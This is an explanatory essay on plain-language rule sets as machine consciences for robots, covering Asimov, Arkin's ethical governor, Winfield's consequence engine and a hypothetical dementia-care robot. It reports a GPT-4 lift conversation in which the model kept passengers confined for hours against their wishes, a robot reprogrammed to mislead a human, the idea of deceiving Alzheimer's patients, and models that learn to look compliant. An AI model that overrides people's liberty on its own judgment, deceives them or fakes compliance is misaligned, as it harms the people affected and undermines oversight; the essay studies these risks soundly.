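# Plain-language rules as a conscience for robots: how they are written, applied and checked, and where they fail

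## Background: how robots came to take rules in ordinary language

A robot constitution is a list of rules of conduct, written in ordinary sentences, that a robot's model is meant to follow or check actions against. Engineers at Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, ran a fleet of office robots under such a list in work they published in January 2024. Some people now call such rules a robot's conscience. In the engineering sense, a machine conscience is a part of a robot that checks the robot's proposed actions against norms and can stop or change them. The term does not imply feeling or awareness.

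Written rules matter most for semantic safety, which means avoiding harm that depends on what things are and mean. Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025) observe in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* that, until recently, robot safety research dealt mainly with collisions and hazards close to the machine. But a robot that moves slowly and avoids collisions can still serve peanuts to someone with a nut allergy or set a soft toy on a hot stove.

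### From a sentence to a movement

A language model is an AI model trained on large amounts of text to read and write ordinary language. A vision-language model also takes in images or video. A vision-language-action model turns images and instructions into robot movements. Many current robots combine the last two. One example is Gemini Robotics 2, which Google DeepMind released on 30 July 2026. Its planner is a vision-language model called Gemini Robotics ER 2 (ER stands for "embodied reasoning"), and a separate vision-language-action model moves the robot's body.

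In *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*, Parada (2026) describes a demonstration with Apollo 2, a humanoid robot from Apptronik. Someone tells the robot to "put the watering can into the green bin in the bottom shelf". It walks to a table, picks up the can, takes a few steps to the shelves and puts the can in the bin.

The planner starts such a job with the instruction and a live camera feed. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), the model accepts text, images, video and audio but outputs only text, so it cannot move an arm itself. Instead, it calls tools, which are functions that a developer has declared in advance and that the model triggers by writing a request. The action model is one such tool, and a navigation program or a web search can be another. For the watering can, the planner has to find the can and the green bin in the picture,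 split the job into steps and send the action model an instruction such as "pick up the watering can".

Hansen and Xu (2026) explain in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* that the planner tracks the progress of each step while the robot moves, retries a step that fails and starts the next when the last is complete. In their tests, the model sorted video frames into five bands of progress, from barely begun to nearly finished, and chose the right band only 57.4% of the time. Any rule that depends on what is happening in the room also depends on this kind of visual interpretation.

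The action model receives the short instruction, the camera images and the robot's measurements of its own body, such as joint positions. It returns numbers that specify the robot's actions. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics On-Device 2* (2026), the model card for a smaller version that runs on the robot, lists exactly these inputs and outputs. Since this model produces no text, it cannot explain a refusal or cite a rule.

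Beneath these models run conventional control programs, which don't use language and keep force and speed within limits whatever the models output. For its on-device model, Google DeepMind recommends low-level controllers for collision-free paths, balance and force, along with other safety mechanisms specific to the hardware, and an embodied-reasoning model on top for semantic safety. Industrial standards also address some of these physical limits. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) cites ISO/TS 15066, which gives guidance on limiting power and force in robots that work beside people.

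A controller can stop an arm that presses too hard, but it has no information about whether the cup in the robot's hand holds tea or bleach. A rule about the cup's contents has to take effect in the planner, which reads sentences and chooses the steps, or in the training of the models.

### The Three Laws and "Runaround"

The idea of governing robots with a few sentences came long before any robot could read them. Isaac Asimov first set out his Three Laws of Robotics in "Runaround", a short story published in March 1942. The First Law forbids a robot to injure a human being or, by doing nothing, to let one come to harm. The Second requires it to obey human orders unless they conflict with the First. The Third requires it to protect its own existence unless this conflicts with the first two.

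In the story, two engineers, Powell and Donovan, are restarting an abandoned mining station on Mercury. Their life support needs selenium, so Donovan sends a robot called Speedy to fetch some from a nearby pool. When Speedy does not return, they find it running in a wide circle around the pool and babbling as if drunk. Danger near the pool threatens the robot, so the Third Law conflicts with the Second. The Second should outweigh the Third, but Donovan gave the order casually, and the manufacturer had strengthened the Third Law in Speedy because the robot was so expensive. Speedy circles at the distance where the two laws balance. The men cannot call it back, and when they put down oxalic acid, which could destroy it, Speedy only shifts to a new circle. Finally Powell walks out into the lethal heat, and the First Law, which outweighs the other two, makes Speedy rescue him.

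The trouble in "Runaround" comes from how much weight each law carries, not from anyone misreading one. Asimov also saw that the definition of a single word could cause harm. Singer (2009), in *Isaac Asimov's Laws of Robotics Are Wrong*, recalls a story in which robots count only one group of people as "human" and commit genocide without breaking any of the laws.

### Why English was the obstacle

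Singer's essay also reports two roboticists' objections to Asimov's laws. Rodney Brooks, of the robot maker iRobot, told people who asked about the laws that he could not build them into his machines. Daniel Wilson complained, in a remark roboticists still repeat, that the laws "are in English" and asked how anyone was supposed to program that. Bringsjord, Arkoudas and Bello had made the same point three years earlier in *Toward a General Logicist Methodology for Engineering Ethically Correct Robots* (2006). They wrote that machines could not work directly with natural language, and would not do so for the foreseeable future, so one could not simply give a robot Asimov's laws and tell it to conform.

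The 1969 project *Talking with a Robot in English* aimed to let people converse with a mobile robot in simple statements, questions and commands. Its engineers built a syntax analyser and a semantic interpreter for the purpose. By 2011 engineers could program a machine in a kind of English. The University of Southampton's *Southampton scientists develop control system to allow spacecraft to think for themselves* (2011) reports on "sysbrain", control software from a team under Sandor Veres. It read technical documents in a restricted language named sEnglish, short for "system English". The team tested the software on model satellites that glided across a glass-covered table on roller bearings.

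To use sEnglish, an engineer first defined an ontology, a fixed list of the concepts the system would use. The engineer then defined a set of permitted sentences and wrote code for each one in a language such as MATLAB or Java. A correctly formed text compiled into a program with no ambiguity. "The manual is equal to the code," Veres told The Engineer in *Intelligent machine brain understands natural language*. Veres already imagined household robots whose owners would update them this way, but saw the use of casual speech as something for the future. The English made the program readable, but the code behind each sentence determined what the machine did. To give such a machine the First Law, somebody would have had to write the code for "harm", and no one knew how.

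Language models removed the need for that code. A developer can now type a rule without compiling it, and the model will apply it to situations no one foresaw. Sermanet and colleagues quote the 2009 remark and respond that by 2025, rules in natural language could steer a robot directly.

Using language models also made rules harder to check. A sentence of sEnglish always ran the same code, which an engineer could inspect, but a language model's interpretation of "harm" comes from its training, and nobody can look it up. The same researchers warn that these models are known to invent facts and that they can be jailbroken, meaning that inputs can be crafted to get round their limits.

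### Three ways for a written rule to govern a robot

The simplest way to give a robot written rules is to put them in the prompt, the text that a model receives before it answers. The office robots in *AutoRT* (Ahn, Dwibedi and colleagues, 2024) worked this way. Their constitution was written by hand and contained general rules adapted from Asimov, safety rules (stay away from people, animals, sharp objects and electrical equipment) and rules about the robot's body, for example that it had only one arm to work with. A language model read the rules and proposed tasks. Its proposals did not always follow the rules, so a further call to a language model either assigned each task to a way of carrying it out or rejected it and gave a reason. The system ran for seven months in four buildings and collected about 77,000 trials. Sermanet and colleagues turn this filtering step into a constitution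 check, which asks a model whether a proposed action, in this scene, violates the written rules. In one of their examples, a robot chef is told to leave the kitchen with the stove still on. The model answers that this is a violation, names the fire hazard, cites the rule and suggests turning the stove off first. Researchers score such checks by the agreement rate, the share of test cases in which the model's verdict matches the human label. (Their papers call it "alignment", a word with several other uses.) The best of the constitutions that Sermanet and colleagues generated from data reached 84.3%. Prompting relies almost entirely on the model, which at every call has to notice the relevant facts, interpret the rules and give them enough weight. Ahn and colleagues say that even a correctly prompted model does not guarantee safety, so they kept conventional controls on their robots.

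Developers can also train a model on judgements made with the rules. In Constitutional AI, a language model criticises and rewrites answers according to a list of principles, and the results become training data of a kind that developers would otherwise collect by asking people which answer they prefer. Jindal and colleagues used a related method for physical limits. They built examples in which a model reasons step by step about a stated constraint, such as a maximum load, before it answers, and then trained models on them. The constraints were still given in the prompt, and the training improved how the models used them, so prompting and training combine well. The survey *Towards Agentic Robots* (2026) lists *Gemini Robotics* with both constitutions and safety training. A trained model has to apply what it learned to cases unlike its examples. Training also leaves no written rule inside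 the model for an inspector to read or a lawyer to amend, and changing a rule may require more training.

The oldest of these ideas is to translate the rule into formal logic. Bringsjord and colleagues proposed that a robot should perform only those actions that it can prove permissible in a deontic logic, a logic that formalises an ethical code. Much current work uses temporal logic instead, a formal language for statements about what must happen always, eventually, or until something else happens. Its building blocks are plain propositions that are true or false at a given moment; *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control* (2026) gives "The robot is in the lab" as an example. With $\square$ for "always" and $\neg$ for "not", the rule that a robot must never point a knife at a person becomes

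$$\square\,\neg\,\text{knife-at-person}$$

Engineers can then use model checking, which automatically searches all states of a formal model for one that breaks a stated property. If it completes the search and finds no violation, it proves that the formal model satisfies the property, which no number of successful trials can do. But a person or program must first translate the English into the formula, a task that *Efficient Natural Language to Temporal Logic Translation for Real-Time Physical AI* (2026) addresses for machines that must act in real time. A robot that sees through a vision-language model also relies on that model to detect whether "knife-at-person" is true of the scene, and the proof does not protect against errors in that detection.

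### The care robot

Suppose a care robot lives with an 82-year-old woman who has early dementia. Her son has given it standing orders to keep her front door locked at night and to send him video of her. The robot has the parts described above, including a planner that reads its orders and a constitution in the planner's prompt.

The case has to be hypothetical, because Google DeepMind's current terms forbid the use of its robotics models in healthcare and in other settings where a malfunction could foreseeably cause death or injury.

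Both orders would be easy to carry out. Turning a key takes little force and sending a video takes none, so the controllers would not stop the robot from doing either. Asimov's laws don't help much. The woman is a human being, so her orders count as much as her son's under the Second Law, and she may well ask the robot at two in the morning to open the door. The online essay *AI Ethics* uses nearly the same situation, in which one person wants a door closed and another wants it open, to show that the laws give no way to choose between two people. The First Law supports both locking the door and leaving it unlocked, since she could come to harm lost in the street or locked inside during a fire.

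A human carer would ask about several missing facts: whether the son has legal authority over her affairs, whether she has agreed to the video or even heard of it, and whether she has wandered off at night before or her son only fears that she will. Early dementia does not by itself determine which decisions she can still make.

Her privacy is a qualified human right, so it may be limited for a legitimate aim if the limit is necessary and proportionate. An absolute right, such as the right not to be tortured, may not be limited at all. Suppose the constitution contains the rule "Respect the privacy of the person you care for". One sensible reader would say that the son's video breaks this rule. Another would allow a camera in the hallway after dark but none in the bedroom. The robot has to act before her bedtime despite this interpretive ambiguity, which arises when reasonable readers of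 one rule reach different verdicts on the same facts.

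## What a robot would need in order to have a conscience

A human carer with the same two orders might send the son his video, lie awake over it and refuse the next evening. Most people would say her conscience troubled her, but philosophers use the word for several parts of that story. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Conscience* broadly describes it as what makes people aware of moral principles they hold deeply, moves them to act on those principles, and lets them assess their conduct and character against them. Dent's *Conscience* (1998) also includes guilt, the "bad conscience" that can follow a wrong act. So the carer knows what she did, judges it by norms she holds, is motivated to follow them, and suffers when she hasn't.

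An agent can have some of these elements without the others. Some writers hold that psychopaths lack a conscience even though their beliefs about right and wrong are often normal, because the beliefs do not lead to remorse. Similarly, a robot's language model might correctly classify the video as a violation of the woman's privacy, but its planner might send the video anyway if the two are not connected.

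Conscience also has no fixed content. In Mark Twain's novel, Huckleberry Finn feels guilty about helping his friend Jim escape from slavery, because he was raised to see Jim as Miss Watson's property. Huck's conscience works as a conscience should, but its principles are terrible. The Stanford Encyclopedia compares conscience to an empty box that can hold any morality. A robot's conscience could likewise work perfectly and enforce bad rules.

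### Functions that engineers can test

Each of the four elements has a counterpart that someone could require of a robot and check from outside.

| In a person | What a robot would have to do | A test with the care robot |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of one's own acts | Keep an accurate record of what it has done and is about to do | Ask it in the morning what it filmed, and compare the answer with its logs |
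| Judgement by norms one holds | Apply its rules to a proposed action before acting | Propose a hallway video and a bedroom video, and compare its verdicts with those of human judges |
| A motive to comply | Let the verdict stop or change the action | Order it to send a video it has judged a violation, and see whether the file leaves the house |
| Guilt afterwards | Detect harm it did not expect, report it and act differently next time | Simulate a night when the locked door distresses her, and see what it does the next night |

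To have a conscience in the engineering sense, a robot needs only to judge its possible actions and stop the ones it judges wrong. Keeping a record and allowing later correction make the conscience easier to supervise.

The table leaves out feeling. People behave well partly to avoid the unpleasantness of guilt, and studies of children suggest that anxiety after a transgression helps them take on the norm they broke. A robot does not need guilt or anxiety to comply with its verdict if the software simply blocks the action. The table also leaves out ownership. People often regard their deepest moral beliefs as part of who they are, which is one reason many countries let doctors refuse to perform some procedures on grounds of conscience. A robot's developer, however, can replace its rules overnight. The four tests also would not detect whether the robot cares about the woman.

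### Arkin's ethical governor

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at Georgia Tech, designed a machine conscience for armed robots. He proposed the project in 2006 and received $300,000 over three years from the US Army Research Office, according to *Ethical Robots* in Communications of the ACM. Arkin, Ulam and Wagner (2016), in *Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems*, describe its central part, the ethical governor, which sits between the robot's control software and its actuators. They named it after the device that kept Watt's steam engine within safe limits.

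When the control software proposes to fire, one module turns sensor data and mission information into logical statements, for example that the robot has identified the target or that the target is close to a hospital. A second module tests these statements against a list of prohibitions, which the designers drew from the laws of war and the rules of engagement. If the shot would violate any prohibition, the governor blocks it. Otherwise, the governor allows the shot only if a rule of engagement requires it. The governor then searches the available weapons, firing patterns and release positions for the combination most likely to succeed with the least collateral damage, and withholds fire if it finds no proportionate option.

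In one simulated mission, loosely modelled on a real event, an unmanned aircraft finds enemy soldiers attending a funeral inside a zone where it may attack. The control software proposes to fire, as it does by default at any enemy it has identified. But one rule prohibits attacks on targets near a cultural landmark, and the cemetery counts as one, so the governor blocks the attack and reports the reason to the human commander. Many people would want that outcome, but the rule protects cemeteries, so it would not have stopped an attack on the same mourners in an open field.

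A second component, the ethical adaptor, changes the robot's behaviour after each strike. The robot compares the damage it observes with the damage it predicted. If the damage exceeds the prediction by more than a set limit, or if people criticise the strike, the adaptor raises a variable named guilt. Each class of weapon has a guilt threshold, and the most destructive class has the lowest. When the variable exceeds a class's threshold, the adaptor switches off that class.

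Arkin and colleagues give an example in which a robot helicopter drops a guided bomb and expects no civilian harm. The bomb kills two noncombatants and badly damages a civilian building. The adaptor then computes

$$0.75 \times [(2 \times 1) + (1 \times 50) + (1 \times 25)] = 57.75$$

Each death counts as one point. The 50 and the 25 are penalties for underestimating the casualties and the damage to buildings by one step each. The factor 0.75 represents a mission of medium military importance. The result exceeds the threshold for bombs, so the robot stops using them and continues with missiles and a chain gun. After a second strike also causes more casualties than the robot predicted, the variable reaches its maximum of 100 and the adaptor disables every weapon until a human overrides it or reviews the mission.

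Of the 77 points inside the brackets, the two deaths contribute only 2. The variable mostly measures how wrong the robot's forecast was. On a mission of high importance, the factor falls to 0.5, and the same two deaths produce a guilt of 38.5. Arkin and colleagues say they chose these numbers arbitrarily to demonstrate the idea, and they deny in a footnote that the robot feels guilt as a human might. The mechanism is useful because, unless an operator intervenes, mistakes can only make the robot less destructive for the rest of the mission. But it lacks reflection. The design includes a review that could turn the causes of the guilt into new prohibitions, but the team had not built it, so the robot continues under the same rules with fewer weapons.

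Arkin and colleagues believe that the design would also suit homes and healthcare, though they expect those settings to need a richer logic. A care robot has another difficulty, because much of the harm it could do builds up slowly. One clip of the woman in her kitchen may be harmless, while a clip every night for a year amounts to surveillance. Batzorig, Ganbold and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanical Conscience*, propose a filter for harms that accumulate in this way. It scores an action against each norm and adds up the violations, weighted by importance, into a total $\Psi$. When the controller proposes an action $u_0$, the filter selects the action $u$ that minimises

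$$\|u-u_0\|^2+\eta\,\Psi(u)$$

The first term keeps the robot close to what it was going to do, and the second penalises violations with a strength $\eta$ that the designer sets. A longer version of the formula adds up the penalties over future steps, and people can audit the deviation so far using a running total called "mechanical guilt". But somebody still has to supply a number for how badly a given video violates her privacy. The formula also weighs violations against other things, which is reasonable for a qualified right such as privacy but wrong for an absolute one.

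### Winfield's consequence engine

Alan Winfield, of the Bristol Robotics Laboratory, once wrote that robots cannot be ethical, but he changed his mind after long arguments with his collaborator Michael Fisher. By the time Robohub published *Ethical robots* (2013), he thought a robot could be "minimally ethical" if it could predict what its actions would do to the people around it.

In *Towards an Ethical Robot*, Winfield, Blum and Liu (2014) gave a robot a "consequence engine", a simulator of itself and its surroundings. For each action the robot could take next, the engine simulates what would happen to the robot and to anyone nearby, and scores the danger to each from 0 (safe) to 10 (fatal). In their example, a person is walking towards a hole in the ground and a robot is close enough to intervene.

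| Robot's action | Danger to robot | Danger to person | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ahead left | 0 | 10 | The person falls into the hole |
| Ahead | 10 | 10 | Both fall in |
| Ahead right | 4 | 4 | The robot bumps into the person |
| Stand still | 0 | 10 | The person falls in |

The robot then chooses by a short rule. If the person is equally safe whatever the robot does, it picks an action that is safe for itself. Otherwise it picks the action with the least danger to the person. Here it moves ahead and to the right, causing a minor collision to prevent a fatal fall. The rule resembles Asimov's First Law, including the part about harm through inaction.

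The team tested the engine on wheeled robots about the size of a hockey puck. One robot had the engine, and another stood in for the human and could not detect the hole, a 60 cm square that existed only in software. Every half second, the engine could simulate about 30 possible actions, each ten seconds ahead. When the robot with the engine was alone, it always avoided the hole. With one proxy human present, it left its route in every run and drove into the proxy's path, which turned the proxy away from the hole.

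The team then sent two proxies towards the hole from equal distances. In 33 runs, the robot saved at least one of them about 58% of the time, both 9% of the time, and neither about 42% of the time (14 runs). *The Robot's Dilemma* (Deng, 2015) describes it as going into "a helpless dither". Nothing in the engine favoured one proxy over the other, so the robot tried to rescue both until it was too late. Chance also played a large part in the successes, because the robots never started at exactly the same place and moment. The engine therefore sometimes detected one proxy's danger first, and the robot set off towards that one.

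Winfield's robot got stuck because a single law applied equally to two people, whereas Speedy in "Runaround" was caught between two laws. Picking one person at random and sticking to the choice would probably have saved more people. A rule about whom to save first would also break the tie, but Deng notes that even humans do not always agree on such matters.

The laboratory set-up also made it much easier for the robot to perceive the world. An overhead tracking system supplied everyone's position, a laptop ran the simulations, and the team had programmed the map in advance. Batzorig and colleagues note that other researchers have since developed formal verification for this kind of decision-making, but that work takes the scores as given. An engine could plausibly simulate the physical dangers of locking the woman's front door and of leaving it unlocked. It would also need a danger score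 for living behind a door she is not allowed to open, which a physical simulation cannot supply.

### One changed line of code

An engine that can predict what will help people can also predict what will hurt them. *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots* (Vanderelst and Winfield, 2016) demonstrated this with two humanoid robots in a version of the shell game, in which a player guesses which cup hides the ball. One robot played the human, who had to move to one of two positions on the floor without knowing which was correct. The other robot had this information. It could do nothing, go to either position itself or point to either one, and it predicted where both robots would end up in each case.

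The assistant then scored each predicted outcome. Let $q_h$ be how good the outcome is for the human and $q_e$ how good it is for the assistant. The helpful robot used

$$q = q_h$$

When the human headed for the wrong position, the assistant waved its arms and pointed to the right one. When the human was going the right way, it did not interfere. Vanderelst and Winfield then changed this one line to $q = q_e$, and the assistant ignored the human and went straight to the rewarded position itself. When they changed it to $q = -q_h$, the assistant waited until the human was heading for the right position, then pointed to the wrong one. The prediction software was identical in all three cases.

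They considered a safeguard in which the robot must confirm its ethical rules with a secure server and shuts down if the check fails. They judged it feasible but unlikely to stop a determined designer or hacker, and concluded that preventing misuse requires law. Rules in ordinary language make misuse easier in one respect, because anyone who can edit the care robot's constitution can reverse a rule by typing a sentence, whereas changing $q_h$ to $-q_h$ takes access to the code and some understanding of it.

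### A robot that revises its own values

Arkin's and Winfield's robots keep the values their designers gave them. The Moral Belief System, a design proposed without an experiment in the International Journal of Social Robotics, would let a robot change its own values. Its designer wanted to know whether the Universal Declaration of Human Rights could apply to robots. Article 1 ascribes dignity, reason and conscience to all human beings, and the designer looked for an engineering counterpart to each.

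The designer based the requirements for dignity on the work of two philosophers. Giovanni Pico della Mirandola argued in 1486 that humans have a special dignity because they have free will and can change themselves, and Immanuel Kant tied dignity to the capacity for morality. A robot would therefore need to choose between alternatives through its own internal processes, even if these are fully deterministic, and to limit its choices by moral beliefs. To have reason, it would need a planner that works rationally, for instance by producing only plans predicted to reach the goal. Its conscience would permit, forbid or demand an action beforehand, and afterwards could lead the robot to apologise or to revise the beliefs that caused the mistake.

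The system consists of a store of value statements, which label situations and actions as good or bad, and software that applies them. When the robot selects a goal, the software checks whether the goal is acceptable. The planner then proposes ways to reach it, and the software checks the side effects of each step. For the care robot, keeping the woman safe at night would be an acceptable goal, but locking the front door would have the side effect of trapping her in a fire. If the store labels that as bad, the planner has to change the plan or find another, such as an alarm that wakes someone when the door opens.

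The robot could also revise its store of values. It would watch what people and other robots do, assess the consequences and discuss them. A group that has always condemned homosexuality may similarly reconsider when it sees the distress that its condemnation causes. A general test, modelled on the golden rule and on Kant, would admit only values that nearly everyone could adopt without significant bad results.

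Of the three designs, this one comes closest to a human conscience, because remorse can change the robot's values as well as its next action. It is also the riskiest, because a robot that learns from conversation can be talked out of a good rule, and the son may talk to it every evening. The designer worried about a different failure, in which a robot with too much morality and autonomy for its common sense watches public places and sends in a task force when it thinks something bad is about to happen. The designer also doubted that anyone could simply load the Declaration into the store. People would first have to turn its articles into value statements and rules of behaviour by hand.

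### Is it conscience without understanding?

A common objection to all these designs is that they imitate the effects of conscience but leave out what matters. *Moral Emotions for Autonomous Agents* uses Arkin's architecture as an example of autonomy that falls short of moral autonomy, which would need a motivational component. The objection also applies to language models. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that we explain a person's good answers to moral questions by their moral competence. A language model's good answers do not show that it has the understanding or concern that would normally lie behind them.

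Keshet (2026) argues in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* that moral responsibility requires an agent that makes commitments and recognises its actions as its own. On this view, a language model turns inputs into probabilities for outputs, and those outputs get their meaning from the people who produced the training data and the people who use the answers. Keshet also argues that drawing at random from a set of probabilities is not choosing, so the model does not become responsible just because it may answer differently on different occasions.

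One reply is that there are degrees of being ethical. In Robohub's *How ethical is your ethical robot?* (2015), Winfield summarises four kinds of ethical agent that the philosopher James Moor distinguished in 2006. An ethical-impact agent is anything whose use has ethical consequences, such as a knife. An implicit ethical agent is designed to be safe, like the blunt plastic knives on aeroplanes or a robot that stops when someone walks in front of it. An explicit ethical agent can reason about ethics. A full ethical agent makes moral judgements and can justify them, and the only known examples are adult humans of sound mind.

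Winfield classes his own robot as an explicit ethical agent, but he also calls it an "ethical zombie" because fixed rules compel its choices and it cannot justify them. Its program compares danger scores, so even "explicit" may overstate what it does. The philosopher Rebecca Reilly-Cooper told him that the robot attends to one kind of moral consideration, the consequences of its actions, and that this is less than choosing the right action all things considered.

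Language models are hard to place in Moor's scheme. The robot chef that refuses to leave a lit stove cites a rule and gives a reason, so on a literal reading it looks like a full ethical agent. But a justification should explain the decision it accompanies. Brophy (2025), in *Black Box Deployed*, notes that language models often construct their explanations after the decision, and that these may not reflect how the decision was made.

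Brophy assumes that language models have no moral agency, but he thinks the objection sets the wrong standard for deployment. He asks instead whether a system reliably behaves as a human moral agent would. His ten criteria include agreement with widely accepted norms, sensitivity to context, openness to correction and partial transparency. He concedes that many of them are hard to measure outside the laboratory. He also distrusts hybrid designs in which a rule-based program supervises a language model, since the model may learn to look compliant without being so. That risk is greatest when developers train the model on the supervisor's verdicts. The model doesn't learn this from a governor that only blocks actions.

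*Artificial Persons* (2026) answers the objection in principle. It finds no conceptual reason why an AI system could not form judgements and restrain its actions in light of moral norms, but it does not claim that any present system does so.

A robot's lack of understanding and its lack of concern matter to the woman in the house in different ways. A robot that does not understand why privacy matters is likely to go wrong in situations its rules do not cover, and good tests can reveal some of those failures. Provided that the check works, the robot's concern for her makes no difference to whether the video leaves the house. It does affect whether anyone could sensibly blame the robot and what she should believe about it.

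### Who answers for the robot

In September 2010, two British research councils brought together a group from technology, law, the arts and the social sciences, including Winfield, to discuss robots in the real world. *Principles of robotics* (Boden, Bryson and colleagues, 2017) reprints the five rules that the group published online in 2011. The group wrote them for the people who design, sell and use robots, because it thought it a mistake to write laws for robots as if they were people. First, robots should not be designed mainly as weapons, except for national security. Second, humans, not robots, are the responsible agents, and should design and operate robots to comply with the law and with fundamental rights, including privacy. Third, robots are products and should be safe and secure. Fourth, robots should not deceive vulnerable users. Fifth, it should be possible to find out who is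 legally responsible for any robot.

The commentary on the second rule describes a machine very similar to the care robot. The machine collects information about a vulnerable person around the clock and sends it to hospitals. The medical benefit has to be balanced against the person's privacy and right to control their own life, including the right to refuse treatment. Designers should consider limits from the start, such as an off-switch and a time limit on keeping data.

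The rule against deception applies to what a robot says about its own conscience. A robot that told a woman with dementia that it felt guilty about filming her would create an illusion of emotion that she would have trouble recognizing. Boden and colleagues would let a robot give an impression of intelligence, as long as the user can find out what it really is, but they oppose using such illusions to exploit people. Arkin and colleagues are more permissive about deception in care, suggesting that robots may need to deceive some patients with Alzheimer's disease to get them proper treatment. Someone has to decide whether a particular deception serves the patient or the person giving the orders, and the robot's own judgment does not determine who is responsible for it.

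*Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (2026) argues that attributing responsibility to an artificial agent cannot replace the accountability of those who create and deploy it. People can still build a robot with a conscience and remain responsible for it, much as a car maker remains responsible for a car with automatic brakes. In the woman's case, responsibility could be shared by the son who gave the orders, whoever owns the robot and should supervise its use, and the company that wrote the robot's constitution. Boden and colleagues accept that liability may be shared, and suggest a public register of robots, like the one for cars, so that an injured person at least knows where to start.

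A machine conscience can also make human responsibility easier to trace. When Arkin's governor blocks a weapon from firing and the operator insists, another component, the responsibility advisor, explains why and requires two people to approve using the weapon. It then sends a message to military lawyers for review. If the son overrode a care robot's refusal to film, the robot could similarly record the rule, his reason and his name, and send them to someone outside the family.

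## From human rights to rules a robot can apply

The Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which the United Nations General Assembly adopted in 1948, is an obvious source of norms for a robot. The designer of the Moral Belief System expected that people would have to turn the Declaration's 30 articles into rules by hand, and there are good reasons to agree, even though the articles are short and plain enough to paste into a planner's prompt.

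The Declaration mainly sets out governments' duties to people. Article 12, for example, entitles everyone to the protection of the law against arbitrary interference with their privacy, and only a state can pass such a law. The European Convention on Human Rights, a treaty that made many of the same rights binding, also places its duties on states. The Council of Europe, the organisation behind the treaty, says state authorities have negative obligations not to interfere with a right unjustifiably and positive obligations to take active steps to safeguard it. Neither the son nor the robot is a state authority. A state may meet its positive obligations by passing laws that bind robot makers, but a rule that a developer copies from the Declaration has only the force the developer gives it.

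Human rights articles name interests, but a robot needs to know which actions to take. Article 3 of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights gives everyone the right to life, liberty and security of person. AI developers already use wording like this. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) paraphrases 56 rules from the constitution of Claude, Anthropic's language model, and one of them requires a response to "support and encourage life, liberty, and personal security". A chatbot can comply by writing something in favour of all three, but a robot with a door key has to lock the door or leave it open. Locking it may protect the life of the person inside but restrict her liberty.

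He and colleagues also reproduce a 2024 conversation in which GPT-4 had to operate a lift under Asimov's Three Laws. A previous passenger had mentioned a deadly epidemic and an order to stay indoors. A couple then got in and insisted on going to the lobby. GPT-4 shut the doors and kept the lift where it was, although it could have left the doors open and let them walk out. It did so on the grounds that imprisonment was a smaller harm than the virus. It still kept the doors shut after eight hours of shouting. After sixteen hours, with one passenger in tears, its reply added only that it would use any available system to alert the building's management. It eventually let them go on the grounds that longer confinement risked doing more harm than good.

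This was one conversation with a model that is now old, so it doesn't show how often current models would do the same. But the same reasoning would easily apply to locking an 82-year-old's front door. The model compared two harms without checking whether the rumour was true or whether something milder than locking people in would protect them. Courts have a procedure that requires both checks.

### Absolute rights, qualified rights and the proportionality test

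The procedure applies to qualified rights such as privacy, not to absolute ones such as freedom from torture. The Scottish Human Rights Commission's *Convention rights and principles* also lists expression, assembly and property as qualified rights. The European Convention treats the right to liberty in a third way, by listing specific exceptions to it. The Declaration is less precise, since its Article 29 allows the law to limit rights in general for the sake of other people's rights, morality, public order and the general welfare. The European Union's Charter of Fundamental Rights has a similar general clause, but the Italian Constitutional Court (2021) points out that European case law still recognises some absolute rights.

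An absolute right is easier to turn into a rule because the rule can be a flat prohibition, but the rule still needs interpretation. Mavronicola, in *What is an absolute right*, finds that the meaning of "absolute" causes significant uncertainty. No purpose can justify degrading treatment of the woman, but somebody has to decide whether leaving her in wet clothes until the scheduled laundry hour is degrading.

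For a qualified right, courts use the proportionality test. Stone Sweet and Mathews (2008), in *Proportionality Balancing and Global Constitutionalism*, set out its full form in four steps:

1. Legitimate aim: the measure must serve a purpose that can justify limiting a right.
2. Suitability: the measure must have a rational connection to that purpose.
3. Necessity: the measure must not restrict the right more than the purpose requires, so it fails if something less restrictive would do.
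4. Balance: the benefits of the measure must outweigh the cost to the right.

A measure that fails any step of the proportionality test fails the whole test, and a court weighs the measure's benefits against its harms only after finding that no milder measure would work. Stone Sweet and Mathews trace the test to Germany and report that by the end of the 1990s virtually every effective system of constitutional justice had adopted its main principles, with the partial exception of the United States.

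The Council of Europe adds that a limit must first have a basis in law, and that the law must be public and precise enough for people to foresee how it will affect them. It explains that "necessary" means more than reasonable but less than indispensable, and that the government must show a pressing social need for the limit.

### Five draft rules for the care robot

A first attempt to turn the relevant articles into rules for the robot might look like this.

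| Article of the Declaration | Draft rule |
|---|---|
| 3 (life and security) | 1. Never leave her unable to get out of the house in a fire or other emergency. |
| 3 and 13 (liberty and movement) | 2. Do not stop her from leaving a room or the house unless she is in serious danger, nothing milder would protect her, and a person with legal authority has approved it. |
| 12 (privacy) | 3. Do not film her or send anyone information about her unless she has agreed or it is necessary to protect her from serious harm. Send the least that will do. |
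| 25 (health) | 4. If she seems ill, hurt or lost, stay with her and call for help. |
| 5 (torture and degrading treatment) | 5. Never hurt, threaten or humiliate her, whoever gives the order. |

Each rule contains choices that are not in the Declaration. Article 13 covers movement within a country's borders, so applying it to a front door stretches its meaning, although the word "liberty" in Article 3 helps. Article 25 covers an adequate standard of living, including medical care, and rule 4 applies only to the small part of it that a robot can provide. Rules 1 and 5 have no exceptions. Rules 2 and 3 contain a condensed proportionality test, and much depends on how whoever applies them interprets words such as "serious" and "milder".

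### The locked door

Locking the door every night restricts the woman's liberty, so the son needs a justification. Keeping her alive is a legitimate aim, but saving himself from late phone calls could not justify confining her. The robot has only his order, so it has to ask him why he gave it.

The lock is suitable if she is in danger of wandering out through that door at night. If she has never done so, it protects her from very little. It may even put her at risk, for instance if she struggles with the handle in the dark and falls.

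Necessity is harder for the son to show. A sensor could wake somebody when the door opens. The robot could speak to her in the hall, remind her of the time and offer to go with her. These measures are less restrictive but may also protect her less. An alarm can be a good substitute for a lock if a neighbour can arrive in two minutes, but not if the house stands on a fast road and the alarm wakes only a son who lives an hour away. The robot would need to know who can come, how quickly, and what is outside.

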